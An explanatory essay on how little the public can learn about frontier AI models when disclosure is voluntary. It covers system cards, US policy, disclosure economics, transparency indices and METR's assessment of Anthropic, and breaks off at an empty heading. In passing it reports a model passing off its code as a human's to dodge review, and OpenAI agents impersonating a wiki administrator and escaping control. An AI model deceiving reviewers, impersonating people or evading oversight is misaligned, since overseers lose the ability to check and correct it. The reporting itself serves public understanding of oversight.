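# What the public can learn about frontier AI models when the law does not require disclosure

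## Who knows what about a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make one by adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. They then train it further to behave as a useful assistant. If a developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called an open-weight model. Most of these companies instead keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers see the model's answers but not what went into its training, how it did in tests for dangerous abilities, or what the company's staff already do with its successor.

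Most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from its developer, mainly through the system card (some developers call it a model card), which is published with the model and describes its tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. Congress has not required developers to publish this information, though a few states have disclosure laws. Governments know more than the public because several companies let public bodies test their models. These bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, a Commerce Department unit that began as the AI Safety Institute, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain.

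### The facts at stake

The information in question falls into six kinds, and outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others.

| Kind of fact | What it covers | What an outsider can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation and data | How many arithmetic operations the training took; which text, images and other data went in | Very little. Outsiders can estimate the computation but not measure it |
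| Capabilities | What the model can do, from writing software to finding security flaws | A good deal once the model is on sale, but only for the version on sale |
| Test results | Scores, and how the testers got them: which version, which tools, how many attempts | Anyone with access can rerun public benchmarks, but not tests that the developer keeps private |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring, protection of the weights against theft | Outsiders can attack the refusals and filters. They cannot inspect the company's security |
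| Internal use | When staff began to use the model, for what work, with access to which systems | Almost nothing |
| Incidents | Misuse by customers, broken safeguards, harmful actions by the model itself | Events that reach users or victims, not events inside the company |

Users want these facts to decide what work and private data to trust to a model. Researchers want to repeat a developer's experiments and find what it missed. Voters need the facts to judge whether a policy of trusting companies is working. Investors risk losing money because of problems they cannot see. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw two new models from every customer for almost three weeks. But a developer may withhold facts because competitors would copy its methods and attackers would exploit any weakness it described.

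### One model, from training to general release

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 300 pages long. This makes the model one of the better-documented ones, and so a favorable case for testing what the public can learn.

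During training, only the company has full information about the model. Federal officials learn about a training run if the developer chooses to tell them. The public learns about it months later, and in outline. For example, Anthropic's system card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Its passage on training data and process doesn't state how much data or computation was used.

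Next, employees use the model before anyone outside can buy it. Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before release. In the April 7, 2026 system card for its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that early signs of the model's strength had made it worry that the model might damage the company's own systems. It therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model could be trusted to act as its developers intended, and then gave staff access on February 24. For six weeks, staff used a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, while the public had no system card for it. Some officials could learn more than the public, because Anthropic gave the model to government organizations for testing and used their results in its risk assessment.

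Internal use also produces evidence that nobody outside the company could gather. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes an attempt by the model to pass off its code as a human's work to avoid a second review. The public knows about this attempt only because Anthropic disclosed it.

Outside testing lets a few more people learn about a model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5 itself. AISI tested the model's hacking ability and alignment, and tried to break its safeguards, while METR, an independent evaluator, looked at whether the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so they can study versions that ordinary customers will never use. Most readers learn about their findings from a few pages in the developer's own document.

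Mythos 5 then went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend critical software. At this stage, the partners can test the model themselves, while everyone else can only read about it. Mythos Preview was never released outside the program. It was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available, so outsiders could not test the card's claims.

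General release changes that only partly. Anyone can test Fable 5, but it comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than Fable 5 at developing exploits. So a member of the public who tries to measure how well Anthropic's newest weights can hack will mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

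New facts about a model keep emerging after its release, and some people learn them before others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts how Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and how the US government learned of their report. On June 12 the government put export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for all users. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says in the post that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, that a new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". These claims may well be right, but they are the company's summary of its own tests and of a government's opinion, and a reader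 would need Amazon's report and CAISI's data to check them.

### Testing, approval and disclosure

People discussing AI policy often conflate four acts. A government *tests* a model when a public body runs it and measures what it does. A government *approves* a model when the developer needs the government's permission to release it. A developer *discloses to a government* when it gives officials information, such as the results of its own tests. It *discloses to the public* when it makes information available to anyone.

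The Fable 5 episode involved testing, approval, reporting and publication. CAISI tested the safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then confirmed on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "evaluate and approve" the models, as 9to5Mac reported, and in a letter to the company he cited its agreement to report "malicious activity". Anthropic published its own account in a blog post. Each of these steps can happen without the others, so the government can test and approve a model without anyone telling the public.

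Testing without public disclosure is common. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier company. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed testing agreements, and that CAISI had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

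It is harder to say whether testing amounts to approval. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after negotiations with the government, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* nonetheless described both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as "getting nods" before wide release. The distinction matters because voters can hold officials responsible for releases they approve, but the responsibility stays with the company if officials only test. Regardless of what the White House calls a test, a company that has just watched a rival lose its newest product for weeks may treat it as a permit.

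A government can therefore review a model without the public learning anything new. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, as of August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models and only selected companies would know its details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. By contrast, an earlier report on open-weight models by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended testing certain powerful models before their weights became widely available and publishing the results "to the extent possible".

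### Light-touch regulation in the United States

The present arrangement came out of a policy usually called light-touch regulation, in which the government relies on voluntary cooperation and existing law instead of binding rules written for AI developers. US policy has at times been stricter, and it has not moved steadily in one direction.

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), leading AI companies made safety promises to the Biden administration and said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, then introduced a binding duty to report, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to tell the federal government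 about their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023).

Until the department wrote its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those as well. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that limit would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach the general threshold for a model. Officials would thus have known who was training a very large model and who had the computing power to do so. The reports went only to the government, and the reporting clauses gave the public no right to see them.

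President Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House (2025) formally notified Congress that March in *House Document 119-28*. In July, his administration set out its alternative in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA's copy), arguing that the Biden order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that companies should be free of red tape. Yet the same plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. CAISI was to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, but the plan's item on national security risks in frontier systems does not mention publication. The administration also accepted that academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments, but let developers decide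 whether to release them.

By the spring of 2026, the models' growing skill at hacking had moved the White House back toward oversight. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but held off because he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. He signed a similar one, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities on confidential terms. The order gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory license.

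Ten days later the same government used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The controls were existing law, so using them was consistent with light-touch regulation as defined above. The label therefore describes the source of the government's power better than how forcefully the government can use it. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to officials, while Trump's lets developers invite officials in, but neither required developers to tell the public how their models had done in safety tests. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation.

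## What AI companies publish by choice, and what they leave out

A company that has no legal duty to publish its test results may still choose to, and economists have a theory about when it will. It starts from an optimistic argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose each firm knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free, but buyers can't judge it themselves. The firm with the best product will prove its quality, because buyers would otherwise assume the product is average. Buyers then expect less of the firms that are still silent, so the best of those firms has a reason to disclose too. This continues until every firm but the worst has disclosed. Buyers can then infer that a silent firm has the worst product, so a disclosure law is unnecessary.

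### When silence pays

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the argument weakens when disclosure costs something. In a simple version, firms' quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers value each firm at the quality they expect it to have. Disclosure costs a firm c, which could be the price of running tests or the business lost when a competitor reads the results. A firm that discloses ends up with q − c, while a silent firm gets the average quality of all silent firms, because buyers can't tell them apart.

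Suppose every firm below some cut-off t stays silent. Those firms have an average quality of t/2. A firm at the cut-off does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so t − c = t/2, where c is the cost of disclosure, and t = 2c. If disclosure costs 10, firms below 20 stay silent. If it costs 30, firms below 60 stay silent, and buyers value all of them at 30, whether their true quality is 59 or 1. If it costs 50 or more, nobody discloses. If it costs nothing, the cut-off is zero, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result.

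Ronald Dye added another reason for silence in 1985: a firm may have no evidence to show. Suppose that disclosure again costs nothing, but one firm in four never ran any tests and has no way to prove that it didn't. Buyers can't tell these firms from those that ran tests, scored badly and kept quiet. With the same even spread of quality, firms that score below about 33 stay silent. Half of the silent firms never tested, and their quality averages 50. The other half scored below 33, averaging about 17. Buyers therefore value a silent firm at about 33, and a firm with a score of 30 does better by not disclosing it.

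Buyers also have to interpret silence correctly, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players predicted these reactions correctly on average, and they withheld more when they expected less suspicion. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence can mean.

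None of these assumptions holds well for frontier AI. Disclosure can be very expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. Outsiders can't rerun private tests. If a system card doesn't mention a danger, readers may not know whether the company never tested for it, found nothing, or found something and left it out. Customers rarely learn later what a developer withheld, so they don't get the feedback that made players in the experiment more careful.

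The simple theory also assumes that each firm has one quality to disclose and one downside to disclosing it, while an AI company has hundreds of facts it could publish, each with different consequences. Publishing a high score on a coding test promotes the model, so the company sees a net benefit. Publishing a finding that the safeguards often fail could help attackers and people who want to sue. We should therefore expect the same company to publish some facts and withhold others.

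### How companies write safety frameworks and system cards

A developer's public safety documents usually start with its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies capability levels at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a severe risk, explains how it will detect that a model has reached one, and plans safeguards in advance. The company writes this policy itself and can change it. It lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

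A system card reports how one model performed in testing. After the tests, the company compares the results with the thresholds in its framework, decides whether to release the model, and publishes as much of this as it chooses, except where a state or foreign law now sets a minimum. Outside auditors do not usually certify system cards as they do companies' financial statements.

The internal checks are also weaker than they may look. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

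Anthropic and OpenAI now publish system cards at about the same time as their models and correct them afterwards. Anthropic updated its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after two days, partly to fix charts that had the wrong model's name on them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. The new text says that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Both companies list such changes at the top of the card, which is good practice, but many customers and reporters will have read the first version, and few will reread the card after it changes.

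Readers may also have read only the summary. In a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and says it responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests. That only compares Astra with an older model. Someone deciding whether to trust Astra with real work needs to know how often it still fails, and has to look in the full system card to find out.

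*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay comparing documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a useful test of a card. An outside reader should be able to follow each step from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets a summary of the company's own judgment instead.

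In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains how it estimated the harm the model could do by helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It used published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgment of its own staff, and it calls the resulting estimates "highly uncertain". Outsiders can read the same research, but even with this explanation they have no way to repeat the staff's judgment.

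### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index found

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies that develop foundation models on their openness since 2023. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt for many purposes, and they include frontier models and many weaker ones. For the 2025 edition, published that December, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (data, computation, money), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on what happens after release. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

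The average final score was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

The 17-point drop exaggerates how much less companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used harder criteria than the previous edition, with 55 of the 100 indicators new and only nine unchanged. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did worse than average. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74% a year earlier. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from previously unpublished information in such reports, so the index partly measures how willing a company is to fill in a long questionnaire for academics.

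Some of the decline in disclosure is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations, but it gave no figure in 2025. Under the same new scoring rules, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

The individual indicators are more informative than the averages:

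| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who provided the computing power | 9 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
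| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Main sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

This roughly fits a theory in which disclosing each fact has its own cost. Companies publish capability scores because they help to sell the model. Fewer publish reports about risks, and Wan and colleagues argue that such reports may make lawsuits more likely. Even the capability scores are hard to interpret, because a model can score well by remembering the answers if the test questions were in its training data. The zero in the last row means that no company said enough for a reader to rule this out.

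Cost doesn't obviously explain why IBM met all 34 indicators on data, computation and other inputs while Mistral and Midjourney met none. The researchers conclude that much of the difference reflects what each company chooses to prioritize. I think they are mostly right about the low scorers, since many of the missing facts would cost little to publish, but there is a more mundane explanation for the high scorers. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model, and a rival would gain little from copying it. By outside estimates, the models that took the most computation are the ones whose developers disclose the least about it. IBM's example therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI could be equally open without losing more.

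### What became of the promises to governments

Companies have also promised governments that they would publish some of this information. In the 2023 White House commitments, they agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests, and made other promises about security, watermarking and research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, got 13%.

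Every company reported on its models' capabilities. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, so a company could protect its weights well, disclose nothing about it and still score zero. Some high scores are also misleading. Most companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce either.

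The commitments were also hard to score because their wording was vague. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that would involve. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. The White House set up no system for checking progress. Even if a company got a perfect score, we couldn't tell whether it had changed its behavior because of the promise or would have done the same things anyway.

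Companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Twenty companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain what they would do if a model crossed one, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published one. The eight include Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

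*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve companies that did publish a framework, using 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework was scored from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and a company got less credit for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%.

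Nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their standards, so a low score against those standards isn't surprising. A better benchmark is what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing text on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Risk tolerance, a statement of how much risk the company will accept, was among the weakest areas. Every company scored below 25% on it, often for using words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Unless a company says how much risk is too much, outsiders can't show that it has broken its promise.

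The study graded only the text of the frameworks, so its scores don't measure how careful a company's staff are or whether they follow the policy. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favored G42.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. There is a serious argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the public can no longer predict what such a company will do from its framework alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from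 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, ten of them on information sharing. Seven experts graded the companies from A to F, using public documents and survey answers collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

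These grades depend more on opinion than the other scores do. The experts choose how to weigh the evidence, and some of them lead groups that lobby for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how much the graders disagreed. Still, the panel rated the leading companies better at telling the public about their safety work than at doing it. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a C+ for risk assessment, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B- and a C+.

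### Late, missing and thin system cards

Scores may not reflect what happens when a company rushes to release a model. In three cases from 2025, a company fell short of its promises without refusing to publish.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring without a model card, although it had promised at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limits and risk assessments. When Fortune (2025) asked about the card, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google still had not published the card a week later. When it did, an AI governance expert told Fortune that the card was meager and worrisome. The expert also warned that versions of a model adapted for work such as coding can behave very differently from the original, so test results for one may not hold for the other. Meta's card for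 Llama 4, released around the same time, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

Google's reply may have been entirely true, but it also meant that people were using the model before the company had published the evidence about its safety. A model card that arrives weeks late is much less useful to a customer who has already built a product on the model. The economic theory does not account for this delay because it treats disclosure as a yes-or-no choice.

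OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-4.1, which it released that April without a safety report. It told reporters that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, were more advanced. That is a defensible reason to do less testing, but OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models. Without a report, readers face the problem Dye described, because they can't tell whether OpenAI ran few tests or ran many and didn't publish the results.

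xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20. In it, the company says that it is committed to reducing the risks of its models through testing and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point to an awkward sequence of events around the same time. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 went past those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, which xAI published in August, left them out. The study doesn't establish why xAI removed them, and there could be an innocent reason, such as a badly designed test. Without a public explanation, though, outsiders can't distinguish a company that improved its thresholds from one that dropped them because its model had crossed them.

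### Five developers compared

The five best-known US developers now all publish some kind of safety document, but these vary widely. Anthropic released a single long system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. OpenAI pairs its full card with a short overview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give "essential information", with fuller results in separate safety reports. Meta published a *Safety & Preparedness Report* for its model Muse Spark. xAI's Grok 4 card sorts the dangers into malicious use and loss of control.

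The table compares the five companies. Each percentage is the share of a topic's indicators that a company met in the 2025 transparency index. The percentages are for the models Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3. The last row gives the panel's grades from July 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
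| Computation | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Information sharing, 2026 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI told the public the most about risks and safeguards and the least about computation. Meta did the reverse, which makes sense because it was then giving away its weights, and anyone who downloaded Llama 4 could study its design. No company in the table did well on training data. The pattern is much the same in newer, longer cards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of parameters, the architecture and the training methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose for Mythos 5.

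Meta has risen from sixth to fourth place in the safety index since 2025, partly because it published a more detailed framework. It is hard to tell how voluntary this was, because Meta, xAI and the three leaders published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. The most recent documents are therefore a poor guide to what companies would publish voluntarily.

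Comparing the models themselves is harder still. In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the published evidence and found that the companies often test different things. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or other settings. Someone who read all four companies' documents could learn a lot about each model and still not know which was the most dangerous.

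## What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, but by then its own staff may have been using the model for months. Companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They may never release some of these models, in which case they would not normally publish a system card. Apart from a few laws that cover internal use, nothing requires a developer to tell the public that an unreleased model exists.

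Giving a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, leaves a smaller gap in what the public can learn, because people can read about the model even though they can't test it.

### How long the public waits

Outsiders can measure the delay if they know when staff got the model and when the public got an account of it. Usually only the second date is easy to find. Anthropic gave both dates for Mythos Preview, and they are six weeks apart. For Claude Mythos 5.1, outsiders can only work out a minimum delay. The evaluator METR had access for ten business days before the model's release on September 1, so the model was running at least two weeks before the public could read about it (METR, 2026).

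Some companies also report on a period of internal use instead of a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's second risk report came out on August 14 and covered February to July. Information from the start of that period could therefore have been six months old when it was published.

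Incidents can take even longer to become public. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how agents run by OpenAI took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. On May 26 they began editing under a name that imitated an administrator's. The public learned of this in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known much earlier. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien give a similar chronology for the wider set of incidents at OpenAI that summer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026). They say the first escapes happened in May, the company gave its first partial account at the end of July, and METR's investigation in August found that things were much worse. They argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are not neutral, but the dates don't depend on that view.

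| What happened inside | Date | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff start using Mythos Preview | February 24 | System card, April 7 | 6 weeks |
| Agents at work in four companies | February 16 to March 16 | METR's report, May 19 | 9 to 13 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents imitate a wiki administrator | May 26 | Early September | Over 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's models as they stood in mid-July | July 15 | Risk report, August 14 | 4 weeks |
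| Mythos 5.1 in testing | Start unknown | System card, September 1 | At least 2 weeks |
| Internal model proves results on 3SUM and shortest paths | Start unknown | Paper, October 5 | Unknown |

In the last row, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted a paper that refuted two standard assumptions, one about how fast computers can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about how fast they can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Any expert can check the proof line by line, but nobody outside Anthropic can test the model. The credit in the paper shows that the model existed by October 5, but not how long staff had been using it or what else they had used it for.

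These cases aren't a fair sample, because each one is something that somebody eventually published. The delays for everything else could be much longer.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders' lack of information about unreleased models matters most when AI is doing AI research. If a model helps to build a better model, which then helps to build the next one, progress could speed up a great deal before anyone outside the companies notices. The companies hold nearly all the evidence on whether this is happening.

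Anthropic gave METR access to some of its internal information. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

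METR learned the date each model became available to most employees. With that date, an analyst can put a model the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

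The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR fitted a trend to the scores and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

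Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures understated the rate of progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

Anyone can check some of this by running public benchmarks on released models and drawing a trend line through the results. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that argument very hard to sustain, and it raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Outsiders therefore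 cannot reproduce the data points that do the most to settle the question.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but substantially unsure of the 80% figure. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the public report does not include the reasons for this guess. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project and has not seen the unredacted version.

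### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

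Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged in a post on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

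In its spring report on whether agents might escape control, METR wrote that, except where it said otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Anthropic was more cautious about the autumn report, which suggests that a company will let an evaluator publish a good deal about what could go wrong, but much less about how fast the company is progressing and why.

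METR disclosed several facts that bear on how far readers should trust its judgment. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question, so the decision doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had something to hide. Until someone else sees the same evidence, METR's judgment of "about twice as fast" can't be much more than the opinion of well-placed experts.

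### The August risk report

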